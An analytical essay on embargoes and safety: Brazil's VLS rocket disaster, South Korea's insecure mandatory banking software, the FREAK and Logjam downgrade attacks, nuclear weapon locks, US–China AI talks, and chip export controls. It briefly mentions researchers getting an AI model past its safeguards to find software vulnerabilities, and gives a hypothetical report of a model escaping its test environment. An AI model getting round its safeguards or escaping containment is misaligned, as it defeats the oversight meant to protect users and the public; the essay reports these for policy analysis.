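The VLS was 19.4 metres tall and weighed about 50 tonnes. Four solid-fuel motors surrounded a central stack. A solid-fuel motor cannot be turned off once it is lit, so it is critical to keep the motors from igniting early.

The first two rockets failed in flight, in 1997 and 1999. The third was on its pad at Alcântara, on Brazil's northern coast, when one of its four outer motors ignited just before 1.30 pm on 22 August 2003. Technicians were preparing the rocket inside the launch tower. The motor burned for about 40 seconds, as designed, and the fire destroyed the rocket and the tower. All 21 people in the tower died.

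The investigators found strong evidence that one of the motor's detonators had fired by itself, but they could not establish why. They considered a stray current in the firing circuit possible, but thought a discharge of static electricity inside the detonator was more likely.

Engineers had earlier removed two protections. The first rocket's firing wires had metal shielding, which guards against static. In 1998 the electronics staff ran out of shielded wire for another circuit, and a memo allowed them to use unshielded wire in both. The staff did not formally tell the project's managers. The second protection was a mechanical barrier between the detonator and the rest of the ignition system. One of these barriers had jammed the ignition of a motor in 1997 and ruined the first flight, so the engineers replaced the barriers with an electrical safeguard. That safeguard could block a current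 in the firing circuit, but not a spark inside the detonator. The inquiry concluded that a mechanical barrier could have prevented the accident.

An embargo seems unlikely to have caused the shortage of shielded wire, because such wire is an ordinary industrial product. The principle behind the mechanical barrier was also available despite the embargo. The inquiry cites a public American military standard from 1984 that sets out safety requirements for such ignition systems.

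### Money, staff and safety management

The inquiry put much of the blame on years of staff and funding shortages. In 1988 the government banned hiring at the aerospace centre that built the rocket, even to replace people who left. The centre hired 433 people in 1994, but 179 resigned. It lost another 90 in 1999 and 2000, partly because the aircraft maker Embraer was growing again. In 1999 the launcher programme received almost no money except for that year's launch. Brazil's space agency had an annual budget of $12 million at the time of the accident, while repairs to the site were expected to cost $33 million, according to *Brazil promises to continue launch vehicle program* (2003).

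Safety staff were even scarcer. Brazilian labour rules required the institute responsible for the rocket to have at least one safety engineer and four technicians, but it had only one technician and an assistant. Most of the 21 people who died had long experience, but only three of the 21 had been on an assignment abroad in the previous five years.

Poor management put more people in danger. Workers connected two motors to the firing circuit on the morning of the accident, while other teams still had jobs to do in the tower. The launch had been delayed, and the inquiry found that this task should have been moved to the next day as well. Each team leader had brought only the people needed for that team's job, but nobody had assessed the risk of having them all there together. Flight International reported that some technicians did not know the igniters had been installed. No one kept a record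 of who entered the tower, so officials had to work out who had died by listing the survivors.

The inquiry described a safety culture that had never been firmly established and had weakened over the years. It suggested that people had lived with shortages so long that they struggled to notice conditions getting worse. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Radiograph of a tragedy* also gave shortages of people and materials as the main explanation.

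The vice-director of the aerospace centre led the investigation and the rocket's own technical coordinator took part, so the investigators had reasons to prefer an account that blamed a lack of government money. But they also criticised their colleagues' management in detail, and their staffing figures come from laws and personnel records with known dates. Johnson and Almeida (2008) point out in *An investigation into the loss of the Brazilian space programme's launch vehicle* that tracing causes back through a complex system is difficult.

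None of the inquiry's general conclusions mentions export controls. The controls may still have made things worse by using up scarce money and keeping away foreign engineers who might have questioned the missing barrier. American engineers, for example, gave advice after failed Chinese launches. The inquiry did recommend more exchange with outside institutions. But the hiring ban, the low pay and the crowded tower resulted from Brazilian decisions. Brazil never launched another VLS and ended the project in 2016.

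The accident also shows that isolated programmes don't always hide their failures. Brazil finished a detailed and unflattering report in less than six months, whereas Britain kept its full report on Windscale secret for about thirty years.

### Why South Korea made its own encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, but each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number to try. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations. Breaking a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, would have taken about 300 million billion billion times as long.

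South Korea wanted online banking with strong encryption, and in 1998 its information security agency developed SEED, a cipher with 128-bit keys. Web browsers did not include SEED, so banks had to add it with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a website install and run ordinary programs on the user's computer. ActiveX worked in Internet Explorer on Windows, and almost everyone in the country came to depend on that browser.

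Kim, Huh and Anderson (2011), in *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, trace this closed system to the government's concern about American limits on key length. Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, say the government developed SEED to protect domestic industries and promote cryptography research. Both motives are plausible, and the American limits would have made an industrial policy easier to defend.

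The limits applied to most of the world, but few other countries developed anything like the Korean system. German banks got around the limits with an add-on from a local company, Brokat, and no law required the whole country to keep using it. The American government began to allow full-strength encryption for approved foreign banks in 1997 and lifted most of the limits in 2000. The embargo gave South Korea a reason to build its own system, but Korean regulation made the system compulsory and kept it in use.

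### What the required programs do now

SEED itself has held up well, but the programs that banks installed alongside it have caused problems. South Korean rules also required firewalls, protection against software that records keystrokes, and tools for spotting unusual transactions. Kim and colleagues surveyed people who used both Korean and foreign banks and found that the Korean programs were much harder to use.

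Microsoft began to retire ActiveX in 2015, and the law no longer requires these programs. Their makers rebuilt them as ordinary programs that start with the computer and accept commands from web pages. A browser normally confines a web page to a "sandbox", where it cannot touch the rest of the machine, and the Korean programs are designed to get round this restriction.

Yun and colleagues examined seven of the programs and found 19 vulnerabilities. They tested them from outside, reverse-engineered their code, and fed them large amounts of malformed data to see what broke. They also surveyed 400 people, chosen to match the population by age and sex, and inspected the computers of 48 others.

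| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Large banks that say installation is mandatory | 13 of 17 |
| Survey respondents who had installed the programs for banking | 97% |
| Respondents who did not understand what the programs do | 59% |
| Average number of programs on an inspected computer | 9 |

Many of the inspected computers had versions of the programs from 2022 or earlier. Two of the 13 banks let customers log in without them, despite calling them mandatory.

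Some of the programs created the danger they were supposed to prevent. The tools meant to block keystroke recording intercept everything the user types, encrypt it and pass it to the bank's web page. Two of them gave web pages too much control, so a malicious page could switch on the interception and read what the user typed, even in other programs.

All seven also weakened the system browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A browser trusts a short list of organisations to vouch for websites, and each Korean program added its own maker to that list. Five left the entry behind when the user removed the program. One of them contained the secret key for its entry, and the researchers used that key to make a false certificate for Google that the user's computer would accept. An attacker on a public wireless network could have used the same method to impersonate any website.

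The programs are also hard to repair. Fixing a flaw often means changing both the program and each bank's website, and the banks are reluctant to alter sites that work. The banks distribute the programs themselves, and the versions of one product offered by nine institutions dated from February 2019 to August 2023. The researchers write in their summary that the makers have patched the vulnerabilities, but according to their detailed list, many were only made harder to exploit. In *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023), the independent researcher Wladimir Palant had already found that the makers were using programming tools about 15 years old. One program included an open-source library that had not been updated for more than a decade.

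North Korean hackers have taken advantage of these software requirements. SC Media's *Websites requiring security software downloads opened door to supply chain attack* describes how the Lazarus group hijacked South Korean websites that required such software and used them to deliver malware. In 2023 the intelligence service revealed another attack, through a program that handles certificates. Yun and colleagues say that attacks that year compromised 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers. The second figure is probably too high, because Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking* reports it as the intelligence service's estimate of how many computers had the program installed, not how many the hackers broke into.

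KAIST's *In South Korea, mandatory financial security software becomes a backdoor* reports that the research team wants the country to drop these programs and rely on ordinary web standards. South Korea could have done so at any time since 2000, but 25 years later its banks, their suppliers and their customers were still tied to a separate system that had lost its original purpose.

### How weak export ciphers came back to the United States

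American companies complied with the limits by building weak "export" ciphers into their software alongside the strong ones. A server that could use both could serve customers at home and abroad. When the limits ended, few people removed the weak ciphers, which seemed harmless because two modern programs would always use a strong one. In 2015 researchers found two ways to make such programs use a weak one.

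The first attack, FREAK, became public in March. The attacker intercepted traffic between a browser and a website, for example on a shared wireless network. When the browser requested strong encryption, the attacker changed the request to export encryption, and the server replied with a weak 512-bit key. (Keys of this type are longer than those for ciphers like SEED because attackers have better methods than trying every key.) The browser should have rejected the key because it hadn't requested export encryption, but a bug in software from Apple, Google and Microsoft made many browsers accept it. The attacker could then break the key in several hours on rented computers for about $100. Many servers used the same weak key for days, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

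Scans found that 36.7 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key, as would 9.6 percent of the million most popular sites. The exposed sites included those of the White House, the FBI and the National Security Agency.

Logjam followed in May and attacked another way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie–Hellman. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, the rules browsers and servers share, so it needed no bug in the browser. The server signed its weak numbers, but the signature did not cover the choice of cipher, so a browser that had asked for strong encryption could not tell that the attacker had asked for weak encryption instead. Most of the vulnerable servers also used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites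 were vulnerable.

These figures measure exposure, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack on a large scale. Companies fixed the browsers within weeks or months. But the limits had ended fifteen years earlier and still left people exposed, including American citizens, whom the policy was never meant to affect.

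## Can safety knowledge cross an embargo?

Some safety knowledge can cross an embargo. John Cockcroft came home from the United States convinced that Windscale's chimneys needed filters, even though the McMahon Act was in force. Canada let its engineers work on the safety of the Karachi reactor without lifting its embargo. One trip was enough to bring back the idea of a filter, but the work at Karachi took years of visits by people who knew that type of reactor.

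Jeffrey Ding builds a theory on this kind of difference in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which examines when the United States helped its rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple safety device as an idea, because the rival's engineers only need to know that it exists, what it is for and roughly how it works. A complex device depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to work together, and they may give away secrets in the process. They first need to trust each other, which takes regular contact.

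### Locks on nuclear weapons

Ding's main example is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot detonate until someone enters a code that the soldiers guarding it don't have. American engineers developed the locks around 1960, when many American weapons in Europe sat on allied bases, some of them lightly guarded. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw such a base and pressed for a lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO.

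The early locks were little more than combination locks wired into the weapon. Later versions used electronics deep inside the warhead, accepted longer codes and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts.

A country has a selfish reason to want locks on its enemy's nuclear weapons, because they make it harder for a thief or a rogue officer to start a nuclear war. But an engineer who explains a modern lock in detail may also reveal how to defeat it and how the warhead around it works. The recipient also takes a risk, because it may have to describe its own warheads to foreigners, and it may suspect them of hiding a way to switch the weapons off.

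### Four cases

**The Soviet Union, 1961–1963.** American officials decided that the Soviets should know about the coded locks on US nuclear weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly to inform Moscow. The United States kept the designs secret, but at that stage Soviet engineers mostly needed the idea.

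**China, 1990–1999.** *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) is an insider's account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped set up its programme with China's weapons scientists, so he has a stake in how people judge it. The Chinese had asked for the locks in the early 1980s, when they let Agnew visit their test site at Lop Nur. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

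By 1994 Hecker's laboratory had concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents an accidental explosion at one point of the conventional charge from setting off a significant nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. Chinese scientists were particularly interested in working on weapon safety and security, but the State Department confined the joint programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear materials. The programme's high point came in June 1998, when the two sides spent a week at a Beijing institute demonstrating equipment for protecting and counting such materials.

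**Pakistan, 1998–2003.** Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials feared that militants might get hold of one. They offered training and ordinary security equipment but withheld the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. One reason, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), was that officials feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better, which might increase the overall risk. Pakistan worried that the Americans would learn too much about its weapons.

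**Russia, 1994–2007.** After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had poorly secured nuclear material and weapons scientists with too little work. Hecker first visited its weapons laboratories in 1992, and American and Russian scientists began working together directly. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads, which was the deepest sharing in the four cases.

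| Country | Technology in question | Contact between weapons scientists | Politics in Washington | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Simple lock | Slight | Hostile | The idea |
| China | Complex locks, safer warheads | Growing, through visits | Divided, then hostile | Methods for guarding materials |
| Pakistan | Complex locks | Very little | Favourable after 2001 | Training and ordinary equipment |
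| Russia | Warhead safety and security | Extensive | Favourable | Technical information and joint work |

### Trust or politics?

A rival explanation is that the United States shares safety technology, regardless of its complexity, when sharing would do little political damage and wouldn't help the recipient build or spread better weapons.

The Soviet case counts against the political half of this account, since Kennedy's officials advertised the locks to their main enemy during some of the worst years of the Cold War. But a speech about a lock requires little of a government, and the Soviets already knew how to build advanced weapons, so the risk of spreading them was small. Pakistan also supports Ding on politics, because it was an important American partner after 2001 and still did not get the locks, but the danger of proliferation explains that refusal just as well.

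Both accounts fit Russia. Its scientists had plenty of contact with the Americans and little to learn about bombs. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 45 or 46 by China. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn.

China is a difficult case for Ding's view, which RAND follows, that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation. Chinese and American scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since the 1970s. Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, came to Los Alamos in 1988, and five Americans with backgrounds in weapons or intelligence toured Lop Nur in 1990. According to Hecker, the scientists were ready to go further, but officials stopped them because they worried about espionage and about China's links to Pakistan and North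 Korea.

Ding could reply that these visits were limited compared with the daily work in Russia, and that fear of espionage is a form of distrust. Hecker's plan also fits the theory, since he wanted to begin with basic science, build trust, and move on to weapons safety later. But politics determined how much contact the scientists could have, so the two explanations are hard to separate with four cases. The theory seems more reliable for predicting what kind of knowledge can be transferred than which country will receive it.

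China also made some progress without the Americans. China says a test in July 1996 demonstrated a device with the safer explosives. Hecker's laboratory thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. Refusing to share a safety technology may therefore only delay it, although ten years is a long time to run a risk with nuclear weapons.

### Advice on failed rockets

In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but not very reliable. A rocket carrying a satellite made by Hughes exploded in January 1995. In February 1996 another, carrying a satellite made by Loral, veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village, killing at least six people. Insurers wanted an independent review before they covered more launches. Engineers from Loral, Hughes and other companies studied the Chinese explanation of the 1996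 crash and sent their criticisms to the Chinese without an export licence.

The advice could protect satellites and villagers, but, as with Brazil's launcher, the same knowledge could also be used in missiles. Hecker reports that investigators later claimed China had gained a "significant benefit" in making its launchers more reliable and, by extension, in guiding its missiles. The government charged both companies with violating its arms export rules. Loral paid a $14 million fine in a January 2002 settlement, and Hughes was fined $32 million.

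The penalties were not arbitrary, since the companies had a commercial interest in the Chinese launches and the rules required a licence. But other companies learned from them that explaining a failure to engineers in an embargoed country can be expensive, whereas staying silent about a fault breaks no export rule.

### The Cox Report

The rocket affair led to the end of contact between the weapons laboratories. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate what China had gained from the satellite companies. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the laboratories. An informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead, and some about six others.

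The committee's report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors had Lee held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks the charge understated how serious Lee's security violations were.

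In 1999 a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence and found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety and the control of weapons before it gave up those contacts. According to Hecker, Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

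China formally broke off contact with the American laboratories. Its weapons scientists had their own grievance, because many Chinese people believed the report and concluded that their nuclear heroes were thieves. When the Bush administration tried to restart the programme, General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". American officials could agree to the first statement but not the second. The exchange between weapons laboratories never resumed.

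Civilian contact continued and did some good. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the physical protection of radioactive materials at 11 facilities. In 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Hecker believes that China's civilian institutes passed some of what they learned to the weapons complex, but he cannot tell how much, because the Americans could no longer observe the complex directly.

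*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University ran unofficial talks with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 without handing over much technology. The talks concentrated on what might go wrong and what a security system would have to do. China could build whatever equipment it thought necessary, so the useful task was agreeing on the threats. Chinese experts at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits and workshops to persuade them to take it more seriously.

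As far as anyone can tell, ending the exchange limited what outsiders could see more than it harmed safety. Hecker calls the exchange one of the few windows the United States had into China's weapons complex. China kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories, mostly on the science behind nuclear weapons and much less on safety. Its scientists therefore still had a foreign partner, but one less interested in the subjects the Americans had wanted to discuss.

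Hecker's account also contains an argument against contact, though he does not pursue it. He says that the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, and that they later rebuilt their own weapons centre along American lines. If engineers pass on good habits by working together, they cannot easily pass on only the habits that concern safety.

### Which AI safety methods can cross?

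The American embargo on AI does not cover published research. Chinese developers can read American papers on safety, so simple ideas already reach them. Methods are harder to share when they also make a model more capable or when people have to learn them by working together.

RAND advises the United States to avoid technical cooperation for now and talk about risk management and incident reporting instead. It also suggests discussing the "red lines" beyond which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm, commitments to take certain precautions if a model reaches them, and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting.

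Its case against technical sharing rests on examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. A developer can use the technique to make a model more honest or to make it repeat Communist Party ideology. A test that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, so sharing this kind of safety research could weaken the embargo.

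| Safety method | What the other side needs | Main risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk protocols and red lines | A document | Small, unless they encourage riskier uses |
| Incident reports | A document and shared definitions | May reveal a model's abilities or weaknesses |
| General designs for tests | A published method | Small |
| Detailed tests of dangerous abilities | The questions and skill in running them | Developers can train on them |
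| Training from human feedback | Papers and practice | Makes models more useful for any purpose |
| Interpretability | Papers and practice | May lead to more efficient models |
| Joint testing of an unreleased model | Access and trust between engineers | Exposes secrets on both sides |

Test designs appear twice because a developer can publish how it tests for a danger without publishing the questions. A brief incident report, such as "A model escaped its test environment", is a useful warning, but engineers who want to prevent a repeat will ask how it escaped, and a full answer may describe the model's abilities and the developer's defences.

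RAND also compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may let people drive faster. A Chinese military that trusted its AI more might use it in more dangerous places, much as American officials feared Pakistan would do with its weapons. This could happen, but the same objection applies to every safety improvement, including those that American developers make for themselves. The objection is strongest for a technique that makes a system seem much more reliable than it is.

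Another objection is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. That argument fits interpretability better than incident reports, which do little to help a rival build a stronger model.

Ding's theory adds a reason to start contact before a crisis, because American and Chinese engineers would find it much easier to examine a model together if they already knew each other. RAND makes the same point and recommends modest contact now, even if the two sides only repeat what they agree on. Hecker's experience supports this, but it also shows that a political scandal can undo twenty years of contact in a few months.

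### Official and unofficial channels in late 2026

Until recently the US and Chinese governments had agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but no regular official talks on AI followed.

The present effort began in September 2026. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi then visited Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The governments soon announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and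 the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The plans match RAND's advice fairly closely. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because an official who receives a warning at night has to know whether it is serious,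 and a developer has to know which incidents to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua is vaguer and quotes no military pledge (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and it presents this as his own view rather than as something the leaders agreed.

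Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Outsiders would struggle to check it anyway, because a human who approves an AI system's every suggestion is still "involved". On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentions that the dialogue had met or that the incident channel was working.

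Unofficial contact began earlier. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western computer scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Such meetings can define a problem before governments are ready to discuss it, as the Stanford talks did for nuclear terrorism. They are less effective at changing policy. Hecker cites a review which found that unofficial nuclear talks between China and the United States improved understanding but did little to reduce mistrust or change what the governments did. Those talks have continued even though competition between the two governments has derailed their official work on nuclear security. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, helped to host another round near Beijing in July (NTI 2026).

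The chip controls have not stopped the governments from talking about AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The meeting went ahead, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. This counts against Paul Triolo's argument that the controls rule out any agreement on AI safety. But a pledge about military decisions and a plan for an incident line require little of either side. Neither requires engineers to share what they know, which was the difficult part of cooperation in the nuclear cases.

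## Have chip controls produced a separate Chinese AI technology?

American controls have helped produce separate Chinese hardware, but Chinese developers still share most of their software with the rest of the world, and their models have learned a good deal from American ones. Beijing also wanted separation for its own reasons, and since 2025 it has discouraged companies from buying some chips that Washington was willing to let them buy.

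### The controls from 2018 to 2026

The United States restricted China's access to chipmaking machines before it restricted AI chips. In 2018 it began urging the Netherlands not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) says that SMIC would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. The controls of October 2022 added AI chips and were the first to target Chinese AI explicitly. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar limits on chipmaking machines.

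Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slower versions that stayed just within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover these versions too. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, exporters also had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the new threshold. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip for China, the H20, and sold more than a million in 2024.

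In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered some model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Just before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

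The new administration went back and forth on sales to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, which it expected to refuse, but in July it said it would grant them. After meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump offered approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put this into effect in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with a review of each case. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and applicants had to list any remote users in China and seven other places (Federal Register 2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff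 on them (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If each cost about $30,000, that was roughly 80,000 chips. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not say why.

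Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US government acted to stop this, which it described as a way of circumventing the limits on physical shipments (BIS (2026)). Since 19 November, an exporter anywhere in the world has needed a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

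Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. This is equal to about 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of similar speed to train its V3 model in 2024, so the rule should catch most rentals large enough to train a serious model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot get under the threshold by splitting an order between them.

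The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there may pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effect on Chinese developers is not yet visible.

### The brief control on American models

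The United States also restricted foreign access to two AI models for eighteen days in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June the government required licences before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to both models for everyone.

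Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the requirement on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter against the Amazon method, and Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary confirmed the change. The November rule also removed the diffusion rule's export category for model weights. The government could still issue another order like the one in June. American developers' terms of service also bar Chinese companies from using their models.

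Anthropic says that much weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order did not keep that ability from China. It did affect allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that foreign governments now have to plan for losing American models at a few days' notice. China reached the same conclusion about chips years earlier.

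### Beijing's own embargoes

China's plans for self-reliance are older than the controls on AI chips. It created a state investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and published its first national AI strategy in 2017. The fund's first phase had 139 billion yuan, its second 204 billion, and its third, announced in 2024, 340 billion. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* says the fund's results were mixed. The fund helped to build SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, but Tsinghua Unigroup, another large chip company it backed, collapsed.

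These early plans did not reject foreign technology. MERICS finds that official documents used to call for international cooperation on AI and that the emphasis on sovereignty is relatively recent. In April 2025 Xi called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software.

In November 2025 Chinese authorities told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The government did not publish the order, and journalists learned of it from sources. The order covered even the weaker foreign chips that the American controls allowed. Private companies without state money could still buy those chips, though officials later discouraged purchases of the H200.

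Beijing is now also restricting technology exports. In October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. These include models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The list is still a draft, but companies have had to register such exports with the ministry since 16 October.

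### Chipmaking machines

China depends on foreign companies most for its chipmaking machines. A lithography machine uses light to project a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced ones, which only ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can draw much finer patterns. Each costs more than $100 million. SMIC has to use older ASML machines, which can make advanced chips only by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. This takes longer and spoils more chips.

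China has domestic suppliers for some other steps in chipmaking. NAURA, for example, makes machines that etch patterns into wafers and deposit thin layers on them. Lithography is still the main obstacle. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, as saying that the most advanced lithography machines were a remaining bottleneck. By 2025 a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. If the machine succeeds, the tacit knowledge those engineers brought with them will have contributed a lot.

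### Chips, native and smuggled

The leading Chinese AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei designed its first AI chip for phones in 2017 and one for servers in 2018, but Taiwan's TSMC made both. American sanctions on Huawei, which began in 2019, cut it off from TSMC. Huawei then redesigned its main AI chip so that China's SMIC could make it. The new version, the 910B, was larger than the old one but had fewer processing cores, which suggests that SMIC could not match TSMC's quality. The later 910C combines two 910B dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) in one package.

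Huawei designed its Ascend chips, but many of them contain dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei obtained about two million of these dies illegally, enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs. In mid-2025 AI Frontiers still described this illegal supply as Huawei's largest source of chips. Chinese designers also rely on a processor architecture from the British company Arm and on Western design software, though Huawei is trying to replace the software. Cambricon, another Chinese chip company, says its chips use its own instruction set.

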